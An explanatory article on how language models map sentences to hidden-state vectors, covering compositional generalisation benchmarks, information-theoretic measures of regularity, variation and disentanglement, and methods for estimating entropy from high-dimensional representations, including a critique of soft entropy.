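# How language models map sentences to internal representations, and what the mapping shows about generalisation

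## Sentences, vectors and generalisation

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, most often to the next word given the words before it. To compute those probabilities, it turns the text into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. The model's input-to-representation mapping is the function that takes a sentence to its vectors. Training adjusts millions or billions of parameters until the predictions are good. The mapping is a by-product of this process, so researchers have to study it afterwards to learn its properties. The mapping matters for generalisation because no training set contains every sentence. The model's output for a new sentence depends on that sentence's vectors and on how they relate to the vectors of familiar sentences.

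### From words to vectors

Text enters a model as tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word or a fragment. For example, the tokeniser of Meta's Llama 3.1 models cuts "corkscrew" into "c", "orks" and "crew" (*Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, 2026). A lookup table supplies a starting vector, the embedding, for each token. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formal picture, in which every embedding has d numbers (4,096 in many current models) and a stack of layers revises it. Each layer adds two corrections to the vector at a given position. The attention step computes one from the vectors at other positions, and the feed-forward step computes the other from the vector at that position alone. The vector for one token in its context after a given layer is called a hidden state, or representation.

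Attention gives the same word different vectors in different sentences. At the embedding layer, "dog" always has the same vector. One layer up, the vector also contains information about the words around it, or only the words before it in models that read from left to right. *Contextual Word Representations* (2019) points out that even the article "a", occurring twice in one sentence, gets two different vectors because its neighbours differ.

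Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared the vectors of the same words across sentences in three early models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. A word's vectors grew less alike towards the upper layers, and the best single fixed vector accounted for less than 5% of their variance on average. Words like "the" and "of" varied the most, though they have few meanings, so the variety of a word's contexts spreads its vectors more than its ambiguity does. The vectors still retain information about word identity. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, looked at the nearest neighbours of each noun's vector in Qwen3-8B, a much more recent model. In early and middle layers, nearly all the neighbours were the same noun in other sentences. In the final layers, the share fell to between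 0.2 and 0.4 for samples with many different nouns, still far above chance.

### Generalisation and compositionality

For decades researchers tested language systems by splitting a dataset at random, training on one part and testing on the other. Success on such a test is called in-distribution generalisation, because the test sentences are new but come from the same source as the training sentences. Out-of-distribution generalisation is success on inputs drawn from a different distribution, such as longer sentences or another genre. A model's scores on the two can differ widely. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) notes that scores on GLUE, a popular suite of language tests, rose from between 60 and 70 in 2018 to above 90 within a year, while a series of other studies showed that models with excellent scores on random splits failed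 when the test data shifted.

Researchers have paid particular attention to one kind of shift, in which known words appear in new combinations. Suppose the training data contain "Ann sings", "Ann runs" and "Bob sings", but never "Bob runs". Any speaker of English understands the missing sentence at once because language is compositional, which means that the parts of an expression and the way they combine determine its meaning. A model that handles "Bob runs" correctly has generalised compositionally.

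The COGS benchmark, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, tests this idea on a larger scale by requiring a model to translate English sentences into a formal notation for their meaning. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) reports that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, scored 96–99% on in-distribution sentences and 16–35% out of distribution. Most of COGS puts new words into familiar structures. A later benchmark, SLOG, keeps the same 32,755 training sentences but tests new structures. Relative clauses and wh-questions occur only in its test set, according to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026).

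These figures cannot be used to judge today's large models. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) observe in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* that such tests suit networks trained from scratch, because a model pretrained on much of the internet has probably already met the combinations the tests treat as new. A good model also should not treat all language as compositional. The same paper gives the example that a trenchcoat is a coat but a turncoat is not.

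It is also unclear what an out-of-distribution failure proves. Many researchers take it as evidence that the network never learned a compositional system. In the doctoral thesis *Information Structure in Mappings*, Conklin (2025) objects that the same networks handle tens of thousands of unseen sentences when the split is random, and asks how they could do that without composing anything. This is a good objection to an all-or-nothing view, but it does not settle the matter because, as Hupkes and colleagues note, a model can do well on a random split using shallow heuristics. Scores alone are not enough to tell which interpretation is right, which is a reason to look at the vectors.

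### Why the mapping matters as well as the cloud

The vectors a model produces for many inputs form a cloud of points. One can measure the cloud's spread, dimension or clusters without knowing the inputs. But the cloud alone doesn't show which input produced which point, and that can be what matters for generalisation.

In this example, each of the four sentences about Ann and Bob maps to a single vector of two numbers. The swapped mapping exchanges the vectors of the last two sentences.

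| Sentence | Additive mapping | Swapped mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Ann sings | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Ann runs | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Bob sings | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Bob runs | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

Both mappings produce the same cloud, the corners of a square, so no measurement of the cloud can tell them apart. If "Bob runs" is hidden, its vector can be estimated from the other three by adding "Ann runs" and "Bob sings" and subtracting "Ann sings". In the additive mapping this gives (0, 1) + (1, 0) − (0, 0) = (1, 1), which is correct. In the swapped mapping it gives (1, 2), which is not even a corner of the square. The swapped mapping is still compositional in the weak sense that subject and verb together determine the vector. But its rule for Bob is the reverse of its rule for Ann, which cannot be inferred from the other three sentences.

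Real models show the same contrast to varying degrees. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits the average vector of a word in a grammatical class, such as "walk" as a verb, into a part for the word, a part for the class and an interaction, which is what remains after subtracting the other two parts. When the square is split in the same way, with subject and verb as the two factors, the additive mapping has no interaction. In the swapped mapping, the interaction makes up half of the variation and the verb's own part is zero. For nouns and verbs in six models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, Houghton and colleagues found that the interaction made up 10–25% of the variation in the deepest layer, the class 4–8% and the word most of the rest. These figures are for vectors averaged over contexts. For single occurrences, 56–72% of the variation belonged to the particular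 context.

In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) tried something close to the swap on real sentence vectors. They took 2,458 sentences labelled with the concepts they express, such as location or film genre, and averaged the vectors for each of the 90 combinations of concepts. Then they left out one combination at a time, estimated a vector for each concept from the rest, and added the vectors for the missing combination's concepts to predict its average. For the sentence encoder SBERT, the true vector was among the five nearest to the prediction in 59% of cases, compared with 4% when they shuffled the pairing of concepts and sentences. Addition still failed in about two cases out of five.

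Measurements of the cloud can also mislead because they depend on which inputs are sampled. Osman and colleagues estimated how many dimensions the vectors of different word classes effectively occupy in Qwen3-8B. Nouns appeared to occupy more dimensions than prepositions, but the noun sample contained over 2,600 different words and the preposition sample about 43. With 25 words in each class and 400 occurrences of each word, prepositions had the higher estimate.

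Work on image models partly answers whether generalisation requires an additive mapping. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove that under standard training and three requirements for successful generalisation, representations must be sums of one part per concept, with the parts for different concepts at right angles. Existing image models fit this only partly. Conversely, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) shows that if the sums hold exactly, two combinations per concept value are enough to generalise to all the unseen ones. Being able to decode a concept from the vectors is not sufficient, according to the same paper. In the swapped square, for example, a flexible enough classifier could identify the verb from any corner, but the fourth corner still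 can't be predicted from the other three.

### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

A language model's vectors have thousands of coordinates and sentences have many properties, so researchers need numbers that summarise how sentences and vectors are related. Much of the work on mappings takes these measures from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948.

Entropy is the average uncertainty of a distribution. If Z takes the value z with probability p(z), its entropy is H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits. If the four probabilities are instead 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy falls to 1.75 bits, and if one outcome is certain, it is zero. In Conklin's example, the word frequencies in *King Lear* give an entropy of about 10.4 bits per word, while a document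 of the same length that only repeats "king" and "lear" has 1 bit per word.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about one variable once another is known. For example, suppose a space is cut into four regions, A to D, with two token vectors in each. The entropy of the region is then 2 bits. Six of the eight tokens are "dog" and fill A, B and C, while the other two are "of" and both lie in D. If the word is "dog", three regions are equally likely, which leaves log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If it is "of", the region must be D, so the remaining entropy is 0. Weighting each word by its share of the tokens gives the conditional entropy of the region Z given the word X, H(Z|X) = ¾ × 1.58 + ¼ × 0 ≈ 1.19 bits.

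The mutual information, I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X), is about 0.81 bits here. It measures how much knowing the word reduces uncertainty about the region, which equals how much knowing the region reduces uncertainty about the word. It cannot exceed the entropy of either the word or the region.

Weighting the words by probability matters because a plain average over the two would put the conditional entropy at 0.79 bits and the "information" at 1.21 bits, more than the 0.81 bits of initial uncertainty about the word. Conklin's thesis uses the plain average to define conditional entropy for a set of labels, so its figures are not always mutual information in the standard sense. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) weights by probability.

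Mutual information does not distinguish the two squares when each vector is treated as a single unit. With all four sentences equally likely, sentence and vector share 2 bits under both mappings, and verb and vector share 1 bit. The mappings differ when the coordinates are considered separately. In the additive mapping, the second coordinate determines the verb, providing one bit of information, while in the swapped mapping neither coordinate alone carries any information about it. But this difference depends on the axes. Rotating the square by 45 degrees makes the average information about the verb half a bit per coordinate for the additive mapping and one bit for the swapped one. This reverses the ranking, although a rotation does not change which vectors can be computed from which. Mutual information measures how strongly inputs and vectors are related, and separate evidence is needed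 to show whether the vectors also combine in a way that extends to new sentences.

### Representations as a kind of language

Conklin builds on three basic ways a mapping can relate labels to vectors. In a one-to-one mapping, each label has its own vector in every context, as each letter has its own signal in Morse code. In a one-to-many mapping, a single label has several vectors, like "dog" with its three regions. This can happen with labels such as words, which recur in different sentences, but not with whole sentences, because the same sentence always yields the same vectors. In a many-to-one mapping, several labels share a vector, so the input label can't be identified from the vector. Any real model mixes all three patterns, and the practical task is to measure how much of each it has. Regularity measures how one-to-one the mapping is, variation measures how one-to-many it is, and disentanglement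 measures the opposite of many-to-one overlap.

Human languages show the same mixture. A language maps meanings to forms (words and sentences). Synonyms make this mapping one-to-many, since "dog", "pup" and "mutt' can all refer to the same animal. Homonyms such as "bank", which can mean a lender or a riverside, make it many-to-one. Languages are still regular enough for people to understand sentences they have never heard. Conklin imagines a language with a different word for a dog depending on what it holds in its mouth. Such a language would be precise about dogs holding bones or tennis balls, but would have no word for a dog holding something new, such as a smartphone. Some variation by context is useful, but too much of it prevents generalisation.

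Conklin and Smith (2024), in *Representations as Language*, turned this comparison into a research method. They proposed treating the mapping from sentences to vectors as "a kind of language in its own right", with sentences as the meanings and vectors as the forms, and measuring its regularity and variation as a linguist might. The later thesis takes a more cautious position that is easier to defend. It uses language as a well-understood example with which to compare other mappings, and holds that the comparison does not make those mappings languages. The analogy does not guarantee that what makes a language easy to extend also makes a network generalise, and Conklin and Smith treated that as something to test.

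They wanted to know what a model learns, when it learns it, and which representations generalise out of distribution. They compared the vectors with known labels of the input to see what the model learns. These labels were its tokens, their parts of speech and its bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens). A mapping might be regular with respect to words but irregular with respect to their contexts. They repeated the measurements throughout training to find out when structure arises, so they needed methods fast enough to run many times. To study generalisation, they trained small transformers from scratch on SLOG and on CFQ, a dataset of questions about films that a model must turn into database queries. The test questions in CFQ use words from the training data in new contexts, so a model has to find workable vectors for new combinations, as with "Bob runs", but on a much larger scale.

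## Measuring how inputs are assigned to vectors

To measure a mapping, Conklin and Smith run a set of sentences through a model, collect the vector it computes for each token, and label each vector with properties such as the token's identity or part of speech. They divide the range of the vectors into bins and count the vectors in each. The counts give a probability distribution, whose entropy H(Z) measures how evenly the vectors are spread over the bins. Counting only the vectors with a given label s gives a second distribution, with entropy H(Z|s). All the measures compare these two kinds of entropy. How to divide a space with thousands of dimensions into bins is a separate problem, but the definitions are the same for any method.

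A small example is enough to try them out. Tokens a and b each occur twice, once after "the" and once after "my".

| Occurrence | Bin of the vector for a or b |
|---|---|
| the a | 1 |
| my a | 2 |
| the b | 3 |
| my b | 3 |

The vector for a depends on the word before it, while the vector for b does not. Bins 1 and 2 each contain a quarter of the vectors and bin 3 contains half, so H(Z) = ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 bits.

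### Variation and regularity

Variation is the average entropy of the vectors that share a label. For a set S of labels,

variation(S) = (1/|S|) Σ H(Z|s),

where the sum runs over the labels and |S| is their number. Token a is equally likely to fall in bin 1 or bin 2, which gives 1 bit. Token b always falls in bin 3, which gives 0. The variation for tokens is therefore 0.5 bits. It would be zero if every token had a single vector in all contexts. It would equal H(Z) if two occurrences of the same token were no more alike than two tokens picked at random.

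Regularity is the average fall in entropy when the label becomes known:

regularity(S) = (1/|S|) Σ [H(Z) − H(Z|s)].

The fall is 0.5 bits for a and 1.5 bits for b, so the token regularity is 1 bit. Since H(Z) is the same for every label, regularity equals H(Z) minus variation. Regularity can therefore rise either because the vectors of each label have moved closer together, or because the full set of vectors has spread out while those of each label stayed as close together as before. Distinguishing the two causes requires looking at H(Z) as well.

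Published values usually lie between 0 and 1, because Conklin and Smith divide each entropy by its highest possible value, the logarithm of the number of bins. This scaled entropy is called an efficiency, and it measures how evenly the bins are used rather than how much entropy there is. In Conklin's thesis, the text of *King Lear* has an efficiency of 0.79, while the document that only repeats "king" and "lear" has an efficiency of 1, because it uses its two words equally often. The divisor differs between the two documents because it depends on how many different words each one contains. This problem doesn't arise when comparing models that all have the same number of bins.

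The per-label quantities were in use before they had these names. *Speakers Fill Lexical Semantic Gaps with Context* (Pimentel, Hall Maudslay and colleagues, 2020) estimated the entropy of a single word's vectors in a multilingual version of BERT and used it to measure the word's ambiguity. The paper also defined the information a word gives about its meaning as H(Z) minus this entropy. As a check, it compared the entropies with the number of senses listed for each word in WordNet, a lexical database, and found a correlation of 0.40 in English. WordNet doesn't record how often speakers use each sense, which may account for some of the mismatch. Even so, the variation in a word's vectors is clearly not a count of its meanings. Ethayarajh's finding that words like "the" and "of" vary most also supports this.

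### Disentanglement

Disentanglement falls when several labels share a region. Conklin and Smith defined it in 2024, and Conklin's thesis replaced their definition a year later. Both definitions use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two or more distributions are by how much entropy pooling them adds. For two distributions P and Q with equal weight, it is H(½P + ½Q) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q). It is 0 if they are identical and 1 bit if they do not overlap.

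In the 2024 version, the divergence is taken between the vectors of one label and the vectors of all the other labels together, and the results are averaged over labels. The 2025 version compares all the labels at once:

disentanglement(S) = [H(M) − Σ P(s) H(Z|s)] / H(S).

P(s) is the label's share of the data, M is the mixture of all the labels' distributions, weighted by those shares, and H(S) is the entropy of the labels. In the example, both versions give 1 because a and b never share a bin. The thesis also applies the measure to writers' vocabularies. Shakespeare scores 0.58 against the twentieth-century short-story writer Raymond Carver and 0.53 against Christopher Marlowe, a contemporary whose word choice was closer to Shakespeare's.

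The two versions can give different scores. Suppose that 1,000 equally common tokens share 500 bins in pairs, so that no vector identifies its token. The 2024 version gives about 0.99, because each token overlaps with only one of the 999 others. The 2025 version gives 0.90, because identifying one token among 1,000 takes about 10 bits and the bin supplies all but one of them. Neither score makes it obvious that every token is ambiguous, and the 2024 score gives almost no sign of it.

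The newer definition is also closer to regularity than it looks. If every vector has a label from the set, the mixture M is the distribution of all the vectors, so H(M) equals H(Z) and the numerator is the mutual information between label and vector, as the thesis notes. Regularity is the same difference, but with a plain average over labels instead of a weighted one, and a different divisor. If regularity used the same weights, the two measures would be fixed multiples of each other for any given text and number of bins. So when they diverge during training, it must be because they weight labels differently and common and rare labels are changing in different ways. The gap is not evidence of a separate kind of structure that regularity misses.

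Dividing the mutual information by H(S) gives the share of the uncertainty about the label that the vector removes, whereas dividing by H(Z) gives the share of the uncertainty about the vector that the label removes. The first share reaches 1 only if each bin contains a single label. If a and b each spread evenly over four bins of their own, disentanglement is still 1, because the bin always reveals the token, but the token explains only one of the 3 bits in H(Z).

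### Separating words from context

Token labels show how much of a vector's position depends on the word itself. To find out how much depends on the context, Conklin labels the same vectors again with bigrams and trigrams. These labels never refer to pairs or triples of vectors. A bigram figure describes the vector of one token, sorted by its neighbour as well as by its identity. The groups are therefore nested, since all the vectors labelled "the a" are also vectors of a. Bigram regularity includes whatever the token already explained, and a subtraction isolates the rest:

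proportion(S) = [regularity(S) − regularity(S′)] / H(Z),

where S′ is the next coarser set of labels. Tokens have no coarser set, so nothing is subtracted for them.

In the example, each of the four bigrams has a single vector, so the bigram variation is 0 and the bigram regularity is the full 1.5 bits. Tokens explain 1/1.5, or two thirds, of the information. Bigrams explain the remaining third, (1.5 − 1)/1.5, all of which comes from *a*, the only token whose vector changes with its neighbour.

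Conklin and colleagues derive the subtraction from the chain rule for mutual information. If x₀ is the current token and x₋₁ the one before it, then

I(Z; x₀, x₋₁) = I(Z; x₀) + I(Z; x₋₁ | x₀).

The first term is the information about the current word, and the second is what the preceding word adds once the current one is known. The order matters because the second term includes only what could not be predicted from the current word. If "Francisco" only ever follows "San", for example, anything the model has taken from "San" counts towards the first term. This method therefore tends to understate how much of a vector the model computed from the context.

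What remains after the finest set of labels is the residual. The thesis describes it in words as the entropy of the space minus the regularity of the most regular set, divided by the entropy of the space:

residual = [H(Z) − regularity(finest set)] / H(Z).

The formula printed in the thesis leaves out the subtraction and divides the regularity by H(Z), so it gives the explained share instead of the unexplained one. In the two-token example, where bigrams explain everything, the printed formula gives a residual of 1, while the description gives 0. The description must be what was intended, because the proportions and the residual add up to 1 only under that version. In the 2026 paper, Conklin and colleagues restore the subtraction but omit the division, although they also present the result as a proportion.

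Conklin and Smith's published values are similarly easy to misread. They come from ten medium-sized networks per dataset, measured at the end of training, and the entropies are averages over individual coordinates.

| Measure | SLOG | CFQ |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of all vectors | 0.957 | 0.953 |
| Variation, parts of speech | 0.920 | 0.936 |
| Variation, tokens | 0.850 | 0.900 |
| Variation, bigrams | 0.754 | 0.837 |
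| Regularity, parts of speech | 0.036 | 0.017 |
| Regularity, tokens | 0.107 | 0.053 |
| Regularity, bigrams | 0.097 | 0.063 |

The figures for parts of speech and tokens follow the paper's formula. On SLOG, for instance, the token figure is 0.957 − 0.850 = 0.107. For bigrams, the formula would give 0.203 on SLOG and 0.116 on CFQ, but the published values are 0.096 and 0.063, which match the drop from token variation to bigram variation. So "bigram regularity" in these results seems to mean the information the neighbour adds beyond the word itself. This is arguably more useful than the quantity the paper defines, and it explains how bigrams can appear less regular than tokens on SLOG even though a finer label should explain at least as much.

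On SLOG, tokens explain about 11% of the entropy and neighbours another 10%, which leaves a residual of 79%. On CFQ the residual is 88%. Part of the residual comes from measuring one coordinate at a time, because two tokens can overlap on every coordinate and still occupy separate regions of the whole space.

### Rare labels and plain averages

The definitions of variation and regularity weight every label equally, regardless of how often it occurs, which can greatly change the result. Suppose a common word accounts for 96 of 100 vectors and spreads evenly over four bins, while four rare words occur once each, one in every bin. H(Z) is 2 bits. The common word has an entropy of 2 bits and each rare word has 0, so the plain average puts variation at 0.4 bits and regularity at 1.6. Weighting each word by its frequency gives a variation of 1.92 bits and mutual information of 0.08. The unweighted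 measure therefore indicates a highly regular mapping, even though knowing the word barely helps predict the bin.

Rare words affect the plain average of spread across labels because a label with only one vector has no measurable spread, however the model represents it. Many words occur only once in a sample of natural text, and even more bigrams and trigrams do, so the average depends partly on the sample. Models with the same tokeniser and text have the same number of rare labels, so comparisons between them are more reliable than the absolute values. Comparisons between sets of labels are less reliable because finer labels, such as trigrams, are rarer.

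The plain average can also produce negative proportions for nested labels. Suppose tokens a and b are equally common. Token a follows only one word and always falls in bin 1. Token b follows three different words equally often, and falls in bin 2 or bin 3 with equal probability whichever word precedes it. The preceding word therefore adds no information about the bin. But the mean variation is 0.5 bits over the two tokens and 0.75 bits over the four bigrams, because b counts three times among the bigrams. Regularity falls from 1 bit to 0.75 bits, and the proportion for bigrams is minus one sixth. Weighting each label by its frequency prevents this, because no term in the chain rule can be negative.

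A plain average may be better for studying how a model treats its vocabulary, because a few very frequent tokens, such as "the" and the comma, dominate a weighted average. With a plain average, however, the parts need not add up. Pimentel and colleagues weighted words by probability when they defined ambiguity for a whole language. Conklin and colleagues do the same in the 2026 paper and call the weighted information about the input "complexity". Another option is to leave out rare words. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) bases its estimates on 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent words and word fragments.

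Weights do not solve every problem with rare labels. If nearly every label in a sample occurs once, the labels identify individual vectors and appear to explain them completely. This limits how many levels of labels can be nested. Conklin and colleagues, who did not attempt estimates for sequences longer than four tokens, found that their estimates for tokens, bigrams and trigrams began to settle by about 5,000 text samples, while those for four-token sequences stayed less reliable.

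### What the labels leave out

The same text always yields the same vectors. Apart from any blurring that the entropy estimate adds, even a large residual must therefore come from some feature of the input that the labels omit, rather than from noise. Conklin and colleagues attribute the residual to the rest of the context, which runs to 512 tokens in their experiments. Conklin's thesis suggests that the residual may include abstract syntax and meaning, but may also include artefacts that no label would explain.

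In "The keys to the old wooden cabinet are missing", the form of the verb depends on "keys", six words earlier. The trigram label for the vector of "are" is "wooden cabinet are". If the model has stored that the subject is plural, this information counts as residual unless the last three words reveal it, even if it follows a strict rule that applies to every English sentence. The same applies to the topic of the text and the token's position in the sentence. A model that represents grammar more systematically could therefore have a larger residual than one that tracks only neighbouring words.

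Labels based on preceding tokens also suit models that read from left to right better than BERT, which reads in both directions, because they leave out the following tokens that may have shaped BERT's vectors. Syntactic labels would help, but they require annotated text, whereas labels based on tokens and their neighbours can be taken from any corpus. Syntactic labels also don't nest neatly with token labels. "Walk" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, so its vectors do not all belong to one part of speech, and the simple subtraction between levels no longer applies.

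Even a complete set of labels would not show whether context has the same effect on different words. If the vectors in the two squares for Ann and Bob belong to the verbs and each corner is a bin, the additive and swapped mappings have the same variation, regularity and disentanglement. Both also have a residual of zero.

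## Estimating entropy from high-dimensional vectors

Variation, regularity and disentanglement all depend on sorting vectors into bins, but a language model's vectors have no natural bins. Each vector has thousands of coordinates that can take almost any value, so hardly any two vectors are identical. If each distinct vector counts as its own outcome, 10,000 distinct vectors have an entropy of log₂ 10,000, about 13.3 bits, whether they lie close together or far apart.

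Differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous variables, replaces the sum in Shannon's formula with an integral over a probability density. Conklin and colleagues avoid it because it has no upper or lower limit and depends on the units. Doubling every coordinate of a vector with d dimensions adds d bits, although the vectors remain just as easy to tell apart. Calculating differential entropy also requires the density, which is unknown for a language model's vectors.

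Dividing the whole space into a grid also fails, because cutting each of 4,096 dimensions in half produces 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ cells, and nearly every vector would again be alone in its cell. Any workable estimator has to simplify the space first, and its results depend on what the simplification leaves out.

### Equal bins on each dimension

In their 2024 experiments, Conklin and Smith treated each dimension separately. They divided the range between each coordinate's lowest and highest values in the sample into bins of equal width, and averaged the resulting entropies over the D dimensions:

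H(Z) ≈ (1/D) Σ_d Σ_b −p(d,b) log p(d,b),

where p(d,b) is the share of vectors in bin b of dimension d.

Such counts tend to underestimate entropy, because a small sample usually looks more concentrated than the distribution behind it. For two tosses of a fair coin, the estimate is 0 bits if the faces match and 1 bit if they differ. Each outcome is equally likely, so the average estimate is 0.5 bits, while the true entropy is 1 bit. The Miller–Madow correction adds (K − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits, where K is the number of occupied bins and N is the number of samples. In the coin example, it adds 0.36 bits when both faces appear and nothing otherwise, which raises the average to 0.68 bits. The correction is zero for labels that occur only once, since K is then 1.

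Stretching an axis does not change this estimate, because the bins stretch with it, but rotating the vectors can, so the estimator is not invariant to all linear transformations, contrary to Conklin's description. Suppose half the vectors lie at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1). Each coordinate has 1 bit of entropy, so the average is 1 bit per dimension. After a 45-degree rotation, both clusters lie on one axis. The coordinate along that axis still has 1 bit, but the other is constant, so the average falls to 0.5 even though the clusters are as far apart as before. Part of any difference in estimated entropy between two networks may therefore come from how their clusters line up with the axes.

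Outliers can also distort the estimate when bins have equal width. If 999 values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a single value is 100, ten bins covering the full range put all 999 in the first. The estimated entropy is then about 0.01 bits, compared with about 3.3 bits without the outlier.

Conklin and colleagues object mainly to the memory that binning requires. They describe a version that stores an entry for every combination of token, layer, dimension and bin. With 50 bins, a single 512-token text would need 8.4 billion entries for OLMo2 32B, an open model with 64 layers of 5,120 dimensions. Keeping running totals over tokens would reduce this to 16 million, but the measures need separate totals for every label. When the labels are 50,000 different tokens, that requires about 800 billion entries.

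An alternative is to fit the regions to the data. The k-means algorithm groups nearby vectors into clusters, each of which serves as a bin. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* used k-means because binning required too much computation even for a model with six layers of 512 dimensions. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) instead trains a small network to turn hidden states into strings of binary digits, and computes the entropy from the digits. For Llama 3.2 1B, this entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, which took more tokens in deeper layers. Both methods must be fitted separately to each layer before they can measure entropy. The autoencoder must also be fitted separately to each token position, and its errors can affect the estimate.

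### Soft entropy

Conklin's soft entropy needs no fitting. It works as follows:

1. Divide each vector by its length, which places it on a sphere of radius 1.
2. Draw m reference points at random from the surface of the sphere.
3. Compute the cosine of the angle between each vector and each reference point.
4. Divide the cosines by a temperature ε and apply a softmax, which turns them into positive shares that add up to 1. The share of vector z that goes to point wᵢ is exp(cos(z, wᵢ)/ε) / Σⱼ exp(cos(z, wⱼ)/ε).
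5. Average the shares over all the vectors, which gives one probability per reference point.
6. Compute the entropy of these probabilities, and divide by log m for a value between 0 and 1.

For a conditional entropy such as H(Z|"dog"), step 5 averages only the vectors of "dog".

In a two-dimensional example, the four reference points are at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees instead of being random. One word always has the vector (3, 0), and an equally common word always has (0, 2). Step 1 turns these into (1, 0) and (0, 1). At a temperature of 0.5, the first vector's shares are 0.78, 0.10, 0.01 and 0.10, and the second's are 0.10, 0.78, 0.10 and 0.01. Averaging the two sets of shares gives 0.44, 0.44, 0.06 and 0.06, which has an entropy of 1.53 bits.

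Assigning each vector entirely to its nearest point would have given 1 bit. The soft version gives more because it spreads each vector over several points. This also inflates the conditional entropies. Each word has a single vector, so its conditional entropy should be zero, but the soft estimate is 1.05 bits. That leaves 0.47 bits of mutual information between word and vector instead of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the mutual information is 0.999 bits, so the absolute values mean little unless the temperature is known.

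Rotation no longer matters, except through which random points the method draws. However, the points describe the space only coarsely. One hundred points span at most 100 of a vector's 4,096 dimensions, and those dimensions contain on average 2.4% of the squared length of a randomly oriented vector. The rest of the vector can change direction within the remaining dimensions without changing any of the cosines. Random points still give a fair idea of how similar two vectors are, since they favour no direction.

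The thesis uses 50 points in most experiments and the 2026 paper uses 100. When Conklin and colleagues halved the number for OLMo2 7B, the mutual information rose slightly, but its curve over training kept the same shape. They say that more bins separate similar vectors and so reduce mutual information. This cannot be right for ordinary bins, because splitting a bin never lowers the mutual information in bits. The rise more likely occurred because they divide by log m, which is smaller for 50 points, and because the temperature also depends on m.

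### Matching the temperature to the width

Random directions become closer to perpendicular as the number of dimensions, d, grows. Their cosines have a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.088 for the smallest Pythia model in the thesis (128 dimensions) and 0.014 for the largest (5,120 dimensions). After tests on reference distributions, Conklin set the temperature to 0.01, which multiplies every cosine by 100. At that temperature, a typical 128-dimensional vector has most of its share on one or two points, while a 5,120-dimensional vector's share is spread over many. The wider model then appears to have higher entropy even if its vectors are no more varied.

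To compare models of different widths, the thesis also splits each vector into blocks of 32 coordinates, estimates the entropy of each block and averages the results. Each estimate then covers the same number of dimensions, but the result again depends on the axes, because a rotation changes which information falls in which block. Conklin acknowledges that splitting the vectors may break dependencies between dimensions, but expects the effect to be small.

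Conklin and colleagues later replaced the fixed temperature with one that depends on the number of dimensions d and the number of points m:

ε ≈ 1/√(2 d ln m).

The softmax in effect blurs each vector into a small bump on the sphere, and a lower temperature makes the bump narrower. If all the vectors pointed the same way, the blurred data would be a single bump, which is as far from an even spread as blurred data can get. When d is large, this distance is about 1/(2dε²) in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The largest distance the estimator can return is ln m. Setting the two equal and solving for ε gives the rule. In practice, Conklin and colleagues use more exact bounds and compute the temperature once per model.

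With 100 points, the rule gives a temperature of about 0.029 for 128 dimensions and 0.0046 for 5,120. Cosines with random points, divided by this temperature, have a standard deviation of √(2 ln m) at every width, where m is the number of points. For 100 points, this is about 3. Comparisons of whole layers across widths are therefore safer in the 2026 paper than in the thesis.

### The benchmark

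Conklin tested soft entropy on Gaussian distributions because their differential entropy has an exact formula. Each setting used samples from 1,000 random Gaussians, and the settings ranged from 16 to 256 dimensions and from 10 to 100 bins, points or clusters. Conklin converted the estimates into differential entropies with a histogram formula, which divides each bin's probability by the bin's width inside the logarithm.

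Binning consistently underestimated entropy, especially in higher dimensions, and k-means tended to overestimate it. Soft entropy fell between them. It was more accurate than binning and slightly less accurate than k-means, particularly in higher dimensions, but had the lowest error of the three with only 100 samples.

Conklin acknowledges that the conversion can add errors, and that mixtures of Gaussians would resemble a model's vectors more closely but have no exact formula to check against. The conversion is a bigger problem than this suggests. In 256 dimensions, doubling the length of every vector adds 256 bits to the differential entropy but leaves soft entropy unchanged, because step 1 removes the lengths. Any information about scale in the converted estimate must therefore come from the bin widths. The benchmark also stops at 256 dimensions, far below the widths of current models,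 and predates the temperature rule.

Conklin and colleagues cite the thesis as showing that the estimator converges to a distribution's true entropy, which is more than this test can establish. They present their own results more modestly, as estimates relative to a particular sample of text. Using the same sample for every model allows comparisons between them even if the true entropy is unknown.

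### Length and the shared direction

Soft entropy compares vectors by cosine, which ignores length, so it gives (1, 0) and (10, 0) identical shares. Conklin tried a version based on ordinary distances, which depend on length, but it was four times slower and used far more memory. Conklin and colleagues defend cosines as standard practice and cite evidence that length mostly reflects word frequency. But frequency is information about the word, so discarding it can lower the measured complexity. The loss may be smaller in practice because most current models rescale vectors before each attention and feed-forward step, but a vector's original length still determines how far the next update can change its direction.

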